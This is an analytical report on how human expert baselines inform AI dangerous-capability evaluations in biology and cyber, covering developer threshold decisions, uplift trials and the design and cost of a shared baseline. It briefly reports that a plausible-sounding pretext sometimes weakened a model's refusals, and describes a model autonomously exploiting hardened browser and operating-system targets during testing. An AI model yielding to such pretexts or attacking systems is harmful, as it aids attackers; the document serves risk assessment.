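The median paid professional is the right baseline for a claim that a model matches professionals, provided that failed attempts are included. First-solve times are good for ordering tasks by difficulty, and they can support a claim that a model is faster than the best teams. Contest ranks are cheap to collect and hard for a developer to rig, but they need to be reported with a description of the competitors and the number of teams that solved at least one task.

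Developers' own reports don't yet reflect this evidence. OpenAI's cyber results for GPT-5.5 rely on difficulty labels and on AISI's 20-hour estimate. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's study of the cyber risks of its Llama 3 models, set a better precedent by timing 62 Meta employees on hacking exercises. Half described themselves as offensive security experts, and the other half were technical staff without that background. Each had an hour on one exercise with a search engine, then an hour on a different exercise with both the search engine and the model. The experts' first hour is a measured human baseline, though fewer than half of the 141 volunteers completed both sessions.

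## Deciding what a score above experts shows about risk

When a model beats experts on a biology test, on the same questions and by too wide a margin for luck, its developer still has to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. The test helps with that decision mainly when a model does badly, because a model that can't explain a failed experiment on paper is unlikely to coach a beginner through a real one. A model that does well might still be of little use to the beginner.

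### Ruling a danger out

Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. They take low scores as a good sign that a model adds little risk but call high scores highly ambiguous.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how lopsided the evidence is. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A model with that ability would beat the experts 95% of the time, and a model without it would beat them half the time. If the model does beat them, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

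$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 32\%$$

If the model falls short, the same calculation gives about 2%, which nearly rules out the risk. Passing the test is weaker evidence and makes the developer only somewhat more worried.

If a test's questions are harder than helping a novice cause harm, a model could fail the test and still be dangerous. To rule out a danger, a developer therefore needs a test that is clearly easier than helping the novice, and its model has to fail that test clearly.

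OpenAI's 2024 report on o1-preview, one of its first reasoning models, drew criticism. OpenAI rated the model "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, one level below "high". It argued that making such a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model couldn't replace. OpenAI was developing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released the model before that study was finished and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead.

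| Test | Clearly easier than coaching a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Probably | No, 81% against the experts' 79% |
| Tacit knowledge | Unclear, as OpenAI published no sample questions | Unclear, 69% with no expert score |
| DNA cloning problems | No, the test's authors had professional research in mind | Partly, 39% against the experts' 60% |

No test in the table meets both conditions. The tacit-knowledge result looks worse in light of the expert scores OpenAI published for that test the following spring. If the questions were the same, o1-preview's 69% was below the experts' consensus score of 80% but above the 80th-percentile expert's 63%.

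In reply to this criticism, the creator of BioLP-bench, the older test of mistakes in lab procedures, doubted that such tests measure a single skill. GPT-4o and an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53% and 48% on ProtocolQA, but 17% and 7% on BioLP-bench. The response to him was that BioLP-bench may simply be harder, since people score lower on it too. A model that matched experts on one test and fell far short of them on the other would be a more worrying inconsistency. This is a good argument for human baselines, but it doesn't explain why two models with similar ProtocolQA scores had such different scores on BioLP-bench.

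Another reply was that gene cloning isn't very hard and that most of the troubleshooting advice is on YouTube. If so, a high score matters less, because the model adds little to what a novice can already find. In OpenAI's defence, the critics could check its reasoning only because it had published more than other developers had.

### How baselines enter the decision

| Decision | Human comparison | Trigger named in the report | Outcome |
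|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, High in biology | Four expert baselines | One of the four | Treated as High |
| OpenAI, Astra, High in biology | Four expert baselines | All four | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| OpenAI, Astra, Critical in biology | None, though experts advised on pass marks | Four pass marks | Below Critical |
| OpenAI, Astra, Critical in cyber | None | Only the definition of Critical | Critical |
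| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, Level 3 safeguards | People with the model against people with the internet, among other tests | A fivefold improvement in that trial | Level 3 safeguards, as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Not stated | Not checked |
| Newest reports of Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices. OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is learning laboratory skills, and it uses the four tests with expert baselines as a stand-in for those skills. Astra beat three of the four baselines, but OpenAI says laboratory studies may eventually change the High rating. OpenAI acts on scores above the baselines without claiming to have shown that the model is dangerous.

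A trigger is most useful when the developer names it before seeing the score. The 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench meets that standard, because OpenAI had published it in earlier reports. The 31% on the virology test first appeared next to Astra's own score, so readers can't tell which came first. (Astra scored 56%, so it hardly matters in this case.)

Anthropic reasoned in much the same way about Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It switched on its Level 3 safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training significant help in making weapons. Ho and Berg think this decision was largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make bioweapons.

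One of Anthropic's triggers may be impossible to reach. In a trial on planning the acquisition of a bioweapon, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the level for significant additional risk at five times that, or 125%. Anthropic didn't state the highest possible score, but if the maximum is 100%, no model could reach that level.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores, so an expert baseline played no visible part in the company's decision. Ho and Berg estimate that published benchmarks made up about 80% of the company's biology tests, compared with 50% at OpenAI and 40% at Anthropic. Outsiders can therefore add many of the missing human scores, as Reed and colleagues did in their audit.

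### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

In its published case for rating Astra Critical in cyber, OpenAI compared the model with the definition of Critical, which requires working attacks on many hardened systems without human help. The case included no human scores or completion times.

In April, OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for GPT-5.5 after the model failed to produce a working exploit of critical severity against any of several widely used, hardened programs. In August, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra because the model's preliminary results were so strong. By September, OpenAI had seen Astra break into a hardened browser and take control of a hardened operating system through previously unknown flaws.

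Astra took 29 hours to carry out the browser attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours on the official release. OpenAI's experts supervised the work and checked the results, but OpenAI didn't allow them to give the model ideas. The company doesn't report any attempt by people on the same targets.

Omitting a human baseline is reasonable for this kind of threshold, because a working attack on a popular browser is dangerous whether a professional would have needed a week or a year to develop it. Knowing how long a professional would take would still help readers judge how much scarce labour the model replaces.

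The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be. According to OpenAI, Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of the 2025 policy, finds the High cyber threshold vague too. It also warns that models might make human hackers far more effective before they automate anything. Comparing hackers' performance with and without the model would detect this effect, which a test of the model working alone would miss.

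In May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The rewrite reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) would be a good time for OpenAI to state how many expert baselines a model must beat before it counts as High capability.

### From beating experts to helping a novice

The argument from "this model exceeds experts" to "this model could help a novice do harm" needs at least six premises:

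1. The questions measure knowledge that real laboratory work requires.
2. The model will share that knowledge with an attacker.
3. A novice can ask for it and recognise a good answer.
4. The novice can carry out the advice by hand.
5. Nothing else stops the novice, such as having no laboratory.
6. The novice couldn't have got the same help elsewhere.

A score above experts directly supports only the first of the six premises. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%. That is well short of proof, but far too high to ignore when thousands of people could die.

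The first premise is stronger for some tests than for others. Ho and Berg find the virology test much more informative than ProtocolQA, which uses published procedures that an attacker could look up. Some evidence also comes from outside the tests. Three SecureBio scientists talked with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours, and in one case the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a study that was still unpublished.

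The second premise depends on safeguards. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 usually withheld practical details, which probably limits how much it helps novices. But giving a harmless-sounding reason for a request sometimes weakened its refusals, and SecureBio didn't test systematically whether a determined user could get past them. OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about any single answer that safeguards fail to block. Open-weight models offer much less protection because users can retrain them not to refuse.

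On the third premise, a model's own score is a poor guide to what its users can do. Beginners using AI in Zhang and colleagues' study outscored unaided virologists on virology questions, but on molecular biology they scored only about half as high as the best model alone. In an older OpenAI test, novices may have done far better than the model alone. GPT-4o's help raised their scores from 20–30% to 50–70%, above the 30–50% of experts with the internet. OpenAI later reported a score near zero for GPT-4o alone on what seems to be the same test. If OpenAI hadn't changed the questions or the marking in between, the novices contributed a great deal by asking follow-up questions and putting the pieces together.

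Sceptics concentrate on the fourth and fifth premises. They argue that laboratory work needs physical skill that comes only with practice, and that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Ho and Berg accept that the usual tests barely address either point. They reply that virologists don't single out physical skill as the main obstacle, and that quite a few people already have access to a laboratory. The second reply shifts the concern to people who are seldom complete novices, so the argument works best for a technician or a student from a neighbouring field.

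Whether the sixth premise holds depends on what "elsewhere" includes. OpenAI's definition of High compares a model with the tools available in 2021, which makes the premise easy to satisfy. Most new releases would add much less if they were compared with last year's models.

Expert attackers can already judge an answer and do the work, so they need less help with the third, fourth and fifth premises. A score above experts is therefore better evidence that a model could help experts than that it could help novices. SecureBio's remaining worry about GPT-5.5 was about expert actors. But OpenAI uses its expert baselines for the High threshold, which concerns novices. Its tests for the Critical threshold, which covers help for experts, have no human scores.

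### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on the fourth premise comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with mid-2025 AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

If the groups were as equal in size as possible, those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the ratio of the two rates, 0.79, has a wide 95% interval, from about 0.2 to 2.8. AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or nearly tripled it. Pooling the results of the separate tasks gives a more precise estimate, in which AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but is also consistent with none.

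How reassuring this result is depends on how large an effect would be worrying. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that such trials should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. By the standard formula, a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold improvement requires about 53 people per group when 6.6% succeed without AI. Hong and colleagues had enough people for this, so their trial is good evidence against an effect that large. The same chance of detecting a doubling would require about 530 per group, so the trial is only weak evidence against a doubling.

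It also shows that a high test score doesn't guarantee practical help. By mid-2025, o3 had outscored nearly all of SecureBio's virologists, and AI had raised beginners' scores on written virology tests more than fivefold in Zhang and colleagues' study. The two studies used different tasks and people, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gain on written tests seems not to have carried over to lab work.

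The trial can't show that later models are equally harmless. Astra scores 14 points higher than o3 on the virology test, and a newer model may be better at reading a photograph of a failed experiment or noticing that a beginner has skipped a step. People have also had another year to learn how to use these tools. The result might still be the same, though, because the 2025 models already scored at expert level and apparently made little difference.

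Ho and Berg had warned before the trial that laboratory studies can overstate or understate the risk. Participants may get a ready-made laboratory and simplified tasks, which a real attacker wouldn't have, but they also have less time and determination than someone who has planned an attack for a year.

### Two comparisons for GPT-5.5

Two outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's biology skills before release, and their main findings seem to conflict. The model exceeded all expert scores on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security.

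SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with people, while CAISI compared it with a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI hadn't trained to refuse. Both findings can be true if earlier models had already outscored the experts, as they had on three of SecureBio's four tests. The virology test was the only one where GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to beat everyone. On the test of rare biological knowledge, it scored 53.2%, slightly below the 56.2% that SecureBio gives for the older GPT-5.2 after leaving out refusals.

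The tasks also differed. According to OpenAI, CAISI looked at whether the model could give technical assistance to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios. This is closer to SecureBio's concern about expert attackers than to OpenAI's High threshold, which is about novices.

Comparing each model with the previous one can miss gradual gains that a human baseline would reveal. OpenAI's general biochemistry test calls for a closer look only if the score rises by 30% from one model to the next. If that means percentage points, scores could go from 30% to 55%, then 80%, then 100%, without any release triggering a closer look. CAISI's approach is safer if it keeps comparing new models with the same GPT-5, because small gains then add up. Even so, finding no increase over GPT-5 is reassuring only to someone who thinks GPT-5 was harmless.

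### Who gains from a low or high baseline

Developers have reasons to want either a low or a high expert baseline. A low baseline lets a company advertise a model that outperforms PhDs, but in a safety report it may overstate the danger and lead to safeguards that hinder ordinary biologists. A high baseline makes the model look less dangerous and postpones safeguards, which have a commercial cost. OpenAI, for example, warned Astra's users that its extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work.

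Ho and Berg think developers have an incentive to underreport dangerous skills or test them too lightly, and suggest trusting outside testers more. This helps, but outsiders have interests too. They depend on developers for early access, and an organisation founded to reduce biological risk may find it easier to raise money when the risks look large.

A developer would show signs of bias if it used an easy baseline in its advertising and a hard one in its safety report. The same would be true if, over several reports, it raised the baseline whenever a new model was about to pass it and dropped the old figure without explanation. To count as evidence of bias, the changes would have to go mostly in one direction, and at least some would have to affect the conclusion about risk.

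OpenAI's record is at most weak evidence that it favors baselines its models are less likely to beat. Four of the five changes described earlier left a higher score to beat, but if raising and lowering the score were equally likely, at least four of five changes would raise it about 19% of the time. The company also treated GPT-5.5 and Astra as High regardless, and it raised the virology threshold when Astra was already far above it. The missing ProtocolQA median is harder to dismiss, because Astra would have beaten it once OpenAI counted refusals as correct.

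Such changes have many possible innocent explanations. A company may correct an error, adopt the scoring that the test's author recommends, or settle on one statistic for all its tests, or a writer may cut a sentence to meet a deadline. A developer can make an innocent explanation much more believable by reporting the old and new baselines side by side for one release and applying both to its previous model.

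### When every model beats the experts

An expert baseline stops helping to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones once all new models exceed it. If harmless models in the calculation above also beat the experts 95% of the time, the chance that the developer's model is dangerous stays at 20% after the test. OpenAI has already retired two cyber tests for this reason.

Harder questions are the obvious replacement, but human scores on them are more difficult to get. SecureBio describes its World-Class Biology test as covering knowledge that only a handful of experts have, and models outscore the experts there too. Another option is to compare models' answers with experimental results instead of experts' answers. In three of Astra's new biology tests, the task is to predict unpublished laboratory results. OpenAI admits that it is difficult to say what score on these tests should cause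 concern, and it relied partly on expert opinion.

Completed human work can also serve as a reference point. In one SecureBio test, models rebuild biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. Astra reached 83% of the published tools' performance, up from 69% for its predecessor. The test can still measure improvement, and it doesn't require recruiting a panel of experts.

For the question of novices, the most direct measure is uplift, the improvement in what people can do with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, the model alone and people with the model, then dividing the third result by the first:

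$$U = \frac{\text{score with AI}}{\text{score without AI}}$$

The ratio *U* is easy to understand but works poorly when people's scores without AI are either too high or close to zero. If people alone score 25% and the maximum is 100%, *U* can't exceed 4, so it can never reach Anthropic's fivefold trigger. If hardly anyone succeeds alone, one extra success can double the ratio. Reporting both scores next to the ratio avoids most of the confusion.

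Trials take months, while new models arrive every few weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose using past trials to predict new models' uplift from their benchmark scores, and running a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction is worrying. Their approach needs many more trials than anyone has run. It also needs benchmarks on which scores haven't levelled off, because a more capable model with the same score as its predecessor would get the same prediction. Ho and Berg suggest a thorough study at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, which is less ambitious and could start sooner.

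A developer that can no longer rule out the danger has to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release, along with "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough. For a model that beats every expert, the useful evidence is how often determined attackers get past its refusals and how quickly the developer notices. Reflection defends its open-weight model by arguing that similar ones are already available, which requires neither kind of evidence. That argument may well hold for a single release, but if every developer uses it, the level of risk considered normal will rise with each new model.

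## Building a baseline that several developers can share

OpenAI's Astra beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and Reflection's Beam beat human experts on all four of its tests. Nobody can tell from these results which model knows more biology, because the companies used mostly different questions and the human scores came from different people. With a shared baseline, both companies would give their models the same questions and compare their scores with those of the same experts.

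Setting one up takes six decisions. The first two are about whom to test and on which questions.

### Agreeing on people and questions

Developers first need tiers of expertise, with entry criteria that an outsider could check from a CV. Three tiers would cover most claims in model reports.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What a model with a higher score can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | At most an undergraduate science degree, and no lab work beyond coursework | It knows more than the attacker it might help |
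| General biologist | A PhD or equivalent, with over a year of lab work in a different field | It knows more about this subject than most biologists |
| Specialist | Has carried out the procedure in the past three years, and a publication or a supervisor confirms it | It "exceeds experts" |

The three-year limit is arbitrary, but every developer would be using the same one.

Developers would next need a single set of questions with version numbers. Any change, even a corrected answer key, should produce a new number, and developers should report each human score with the number of the version people took. With this system, readers would have seen at once that OpenAI's 350 virology questions were a different set from SecureBio's 322. The organisation that holds the questions could also publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, so that two developers could confirm they have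 the same version without revealing any questions.

The set works best in three parts: a few public examples, a main part that developers run themselves, and a reserve that only the holder runs. McCaslin and colleagues already ask for at least one sample question per test, with sensitive parts blacked out if necessary, and a statement of whether the sample is typical.

### Testing people and keeping the results

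The third decision is the protocol, which sets the time limit, the permitted tools, the pay and the marking rule. In their hypothetical report, McCaslin and colleagues base the time limit on a pilot with three experts, who then stay out of the main panel. This uses up three scarce specialists, but it is better than guessing the time limit.

Tests that involve coding need an extra rule, because some of ABC-Bench's biologists lost marks for their programming. Jaffe and Sherburn largely avoided this problem in their test of experiment planning by giving every human expert the same AI coding assistant, Opus 4.8. The experts still had to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI help. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. A shared version of ABC-Bench could adopt both practices, but the protocol would have to name the assistant's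 exact version, and nobody could repeat the test after the developer withdrew that version.

Fourth, a neutral body should keep every person's answer to every question, along with the person's tier and the time taken. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such records for AI models. It introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Each entry stores the original question separately from the wording the model received, and includes the model's settings. A similar format would suit a human panel's answers.

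With records like these, anyone could work out the ProtocolQA median that OpenAI stopped publishing. The records would also help find bad questions. If novices get a question right more often than specialists do, the answer key may well be wrong. But publishing the records could compromise privacy, because there are so few virologists that someone's speciality and years in the lab can identify them. The neutral body might have to keep the records private and run calculations for others on request.

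The fifth decision is the score to beat, which developers should name before any of them tests a model. For a claim about experts, the specialists' median and 80th percentile would be enough, each reported with its interval. Developers that use several tests also need a rule for combining them. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a hypothetical company raises a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model scores above the expert average on two or more tests, and another is that novices' performance improves by at least 30 percentage points. The company gives this rule to UK AISI and CAISI before it runs the tests.

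Finally, the baseline needs an expiry date. Two years seems reasonable, or sooner if the questions leak or every new model beats the specialists. Each new edition should keep some of the old questions so statisticians can link the new scores to the old ones.

### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, is the closest thing to a shared rule on human scores. Five of its 28 criteria concern baselines. Three apply when a developer reports a human score, and two apply when it doesn't.

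| Subject | Minimum | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | How many there were and what qualified them, including experts' fields and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias, such as all of them coming from one research group |
| Their scores | Suitable summary statistics | A measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing the statistic, and any important differences from the AI's test |
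| Their working conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated them, how long they spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |
| Reason for having no human score | A brief explanation | Supporting details, such as a rough cost |
| Substitute for a human score | Another way to interpret the model's result | Why the comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |

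A report gets one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting the minimum, and nothing otherwise. The details must be in the model report itself, even if another organisation tested the people. A developer that only cites SecureBio's paper therefore gets no credit for the details about the virologists in that paper.

McCaslin and colleagues expect two main good reasons for leaving out a human score. Cost, law or safety may make testing people impossible, or the results may be uninformative, for instance because weaker models already score far above experts. As a substitute, a developer can ask specialists what score would worry them. In one hypothetical example, eight biosecurity experts agree on a range after three rounds of questions. A developer whose model isn't at the frontier can instead compare it with a stronger one, though McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting"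 effect, in which the comparison models keep improving and the comparison obscures how capable all the models have become.

STREAM only governs what developers report, so two baselines can both get full marks without being equivalent. Suppose one developer tests fifteen virologists for eight hours, and they average 45%. Another gives five general biologists ten minutes per question, and they average 20%. If both developers describe their panels completely, both get full marks, yet a model that scores 30% would be below the first developer's expert baseline and above the second's.

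### Linking two panels through common questions

Developers that already have their own panels can still use their results. If two panels have answered some of the same questions, a statistician can use those answers to estimate how much stronger one panel is, then adjust the scores on a test that only one panel took.

Say that panel A gets 60% of the common questions right and panel B gets 45%. The usual method converts each score *p* to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

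$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} - \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} = 0.41 - (-0.20) = 0.61$$

Only panel B took the second test, and it scored 40%, which is −0.41 in log-odds. Adding 0.61 gives 0.20, and converting back gives panel A's likely score:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.20}} \approx 55\%$$

A model that scores 48% on the second test therefore beats panel B but would probably lose to panel A.

Adding the 15-point gap to 40% also gives 55%, but only because these scores happen to mirror each other. If panel B had scored 10% on the second test, the log-odds method would give panel A 17%, while addition would give it 25%. If B had scored 95%, addition would give A 110%, which is impossible.

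The method assumes, among other things, that the questions are equally difficult, or at least that both tests have the same mix of difficulties. Suppose half of the common questions are easy and half are hard. Panel A gets 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, while panel B gets 82% and 8%. Their averages are still 60% and 45%, but within each half the gap is about 1.4 in log-odds instead of 0.61. If the second test's questions are all equally difficult, panel A's likely score on it rises from 55% to 73%. A model that scored 65% would then be below the panel's likely score instead of above it.

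The two tests must also draw on the same skill. If panel A did better because its members are virologists, their advantage may disappear on a test of DNA cloning. Both panels need the same time and tools. The formula also assumes that nobody guesses correctly, which is nearly true of multiple-response questions but not of single-select ones.

Even if all of this holds, small panels make the link imprecise. With twelve people in each panel and a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the 0.61 is about 0.2. Panel A's equivalent score could be from about 45% to 65%, even if B's 40% were exact. The model's 48% falls inside that range, so it is far from certain that panel A would outscore the model.

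Item-level results remove the need to assume equal difficulty, because a statistician can estimate each question's difficulty from the answers:

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = a_i - d_j$$

Here *P* is the chance that person *i* gets question *j* right, *a* is the person's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends a related method, the generalised linear mixed model, for AI tests. Its researchers used the method to estimate the difficulty of the questions and the uncertainty in the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The same analysis could include people as extra test-takers.

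This method still assumes that one underlying ability drives most of the answers, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* says needs careful checking. A simple check is to estimate the difficulty of each common question separately for the two panels. If the cloning questions are much harder for one panel than for the other, relative to the rest of the test, a single number can't describe the gap between the panels.

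Linking is also possible without common questions, but it requires bolder assumptions. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, aim to put AI results on a scale based on the whole world's population. If the scale uses base 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and one that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Since nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, they give a language model the results and demographic details of one group and ask it to predict how another group would do.

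Romero and colleagues report small errors when they check their best predictions against real subgroups in school and reasoning tests. Virologists are a harder case because there is little data on how a retrovirus specialist compares with a plant geneticist. The language model's predictions would mostly be guesses, and they would help to decide whether another language model exceeds experts, so a few dozen common questions are a safer link.

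### What a panel would cost

Existing panels have been cheap. At $200 per finished task, the 34 scored submissions behind ABC-Bench's human scores cost about $6,800. McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical panel of fifteen experts, each paid $200 an hour for eight hours, which would cost at most $27,000 including bonuses.

A shared panel would need more people. Suppose the set has 180 questions and each person answers 60, including 20 that everyone answers and 40 that vary by person. At 20 minutes per question, each person would work for 20 hours. With 36 people in each tier, every question would get at least nine answers per tier, and the 20 common questions would allow comparisons between people in different fields.

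| Item | People | Hours each | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 36 | 20 | $200 | $144,000 |
| General biologists | 36 | 20 | $100 | $72,000 |
| Novices | 36 | 20 | $50 | $36,000 |
| Bonuses, at 10% of pay | – | – | – | $25,200 |
| Staff time to recruit, check and supervise | 108 | 5 | $60 | $32,400 |
| Total | | | | $309,600 |

The rates for specialists and novices match those in McCaslin and colleagues' example and Zhang and colleagues' study of beginners. The rest are guesses. If five developers split the cost, each would pay about $62,000. For comparison, *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) reports that just running AI agents on its benchmark cost over $57,000.

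Thirty-six people per tier is a compromise between precision and ease of recruitment. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% margin of error on the average is about 4 points, compared with about 8 for a panel of twelve. Halving the margin again would take about four times as many people.

The table leaves out the cost of writing the questions. Poeltl and colleagues needed about 2,095 person-hours to develop 101 spreadsheet tasks, or 21 hours each. A biology question should take less time. If each one takes ten expert hours at $200 an hour, replacing 60 questions would cost $120,000 at every renewal.

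Recruiting specialists may be harder than raising money, because nobody should answer a question that they wrote or have already seen. There are so few virologists that replacing the panel every two years could soon exhaust the supply of those willing to take part. Cyber has more professionals, but the tasks take longer. The ten who attacked the university network earned $20,000 in total, and their work provided human scores for only that network.

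### Who could run it

Parts of a shared baseline already exist. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the Virology Capabilities Test is "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. TakeoverBench lists virology scores for ten models from these three companies, and nine of them are above the virologists' average of 22.1%. This is roughly the kind of comparison a shared baseline should allow, if all ten models took the same edition of the test in the same format.

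That condition is hard to guarantee. The companies that Reed and colleagues audited didn't all use the same edition or answer format, so developers evidently need to agree on a protocol as well as share a file of questions.

SecureBio comes closer to a shared baseline by running the tests itself. It gives models from several developers the same questions, treats refusals the same way and compares every model with the same experts. This let it report that GPT-5.5 was the second model from any company to outscore every virologist in the comparison, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio had access to the GPT-5.5 versions it tested for only a week, from 2 to 9 April 2026, which was enough time to run the models but not to recruit experts. Human scores therefore have to exist beforehand, but only three of the nine tasks in SecureBio's test of work with biological AI tools have them.

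Government institutes could contribute to a shared baseline in different ways. UK AISI tests several developers' models and has already timed experts on some of its cyber tasks, so it has the beginnings of a shared cyber baseline. CAISI is part of NIST, which has some experience of keeping test data secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme, AITE, that tests models on data they haven't seen. The programme starts with models that handle images as well as text, not with biology or hacking.

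Official guidance so far leaves the choice to developers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sets out draft voluntary practices for benchmark tests, on which CAISI invited comments until the end of March 2026. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists expert capability assessment and human uplift studies as separate kinds of evaluation. A shared baseline would support the first kind, which tests whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level. McCaslin and colleagues call dangerous-capability tests a key component of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code therefore gives developers a reason to run these tests, and a common human score would make the results easier for regulators to compare.

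The best arrangement is probably for an outside group such as SecureBio to recruit the panel and for a government institute to hold the records and the reserve questions. The Forum could collect the money and distribute the main set, but it shouldn't hold the reserve, because its members are the companies the test is meant to evaluate.

### Objections to sharing

Some of the most relevant questions are too dangerous to circulate. Anyone who reads a question about making a particular pathogen spread more easily, including the panel, could learn something from it. Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing related but safer skills in the shared set. SecureBio's virology test leaves out overtly hazardous material and still covers methods with dangerous uses. For questions that remain too dangerous to share, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show the sensitive details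 to an independent body, which confirms in the model report that it has seen them.

Even so, a small panel of vetted people has to answer the hazardous questions to give them a human score. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical examples, US export rules also restrict who may take part and add 6 to 12 months for approvals. A shared baseline for the most sensitive questions may therefore have to be national, with each country's panel also answering a common set of safer questions so that results can be compared across countries.

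A shared test is more likely than a private one to leak into training data, because more organisations hold copies. If each holder has a 2% chance per year of leaking the questions, the chance that at least one of five holders does so is nearly 10% in one year and 18% over two. A neutral tester reduces the risk but can't eliminate it, since questions usually reach a model through its developer's servers. Developers would have to agree not to keep the questions.

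If a model does much better on the questions in circulation than on the reserve questions, and people don't, it has probably seen the circulating questions in training. But with 140 questions in circulation and 40 in reserve, a gap of less than about 18 points could easily be luck. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that contamination is a manageable problem compared with relying on poorly validated results. This is less convincing for a benchmark that took 36 virologists to calibrate than for an ordinary one.

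Developers also worry about different attackers. OpenAI's High threshold covers helping novices with known threats, while Anthropic's CB-2 covers novel weapons. But developers can agree on a human score even if they disagree about what it implies, because the score only describes what certain people can do. With results for each question, a company that cares mainly about viruses could calculate the specialists' score on the virus questions alone. It would have to choose those questions before testing its model, so that it couldn't pick the ones on which the model looks safest.

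The objection about relying on one test is stronger. If every developer uses the same questions, an error in the answer key or a gap in what the test covers misleads all of them. Influence is already concentrated in SecureBio, which wrote the virology test, tests models for developers, and employs two of the people who wrote STREAM. This doesn't mean its work is flawed, but few people are able to check. A shared baseline should cover at least two tests from different organisations, and developers should keep running their own tests as well.

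The most basic objection is that there is no correct group of people to compare a model with. Poeltl and colleagues give this reason for not reporting a human pass rate on MBABench-2.0, their benchmark of 101 financial spreadsheet tasks. The rate would depend on how experienced the people are, how long they get, and whether anyone reviews their work before it is marked. There is no standard choice for any of these, and different choices could give very different results. Even with those choices fixed, each task would need several qualified people, and the hardest would take an estimated 33 hours. Poeltl and colleagues instead define a pass by what good work requires, and use difficulty levels and estimated times to relate the tasks to people.

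This approach suits finance better than biology. Accountants and bankers largely agree on what a good spreadsheet looks like, so the benchmark has a standard to apply. Nobody has a comparable standard for how many virology questions a model must answer correctly before it is dangerous. The estimates don't avoid the problem entirely either, because the 33-hour figure assumes a modeller with at least three years' experience, which is also a choice of setting.

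The better reply is to report several scores instead of one. Testing people in several tiers of experience shows how experience affects scores, and having some specialists check each other's answers shows the effect of review. The time limit still has to be the same for everyone, but if the records include how long each person took, readers can see whether more time would have helped. If general biologists score 40% and specialists 55%, a developer whose model scores 48% can report both comparisons without deciding which group counts as "experts", and readers can use whichever comparison they care about.
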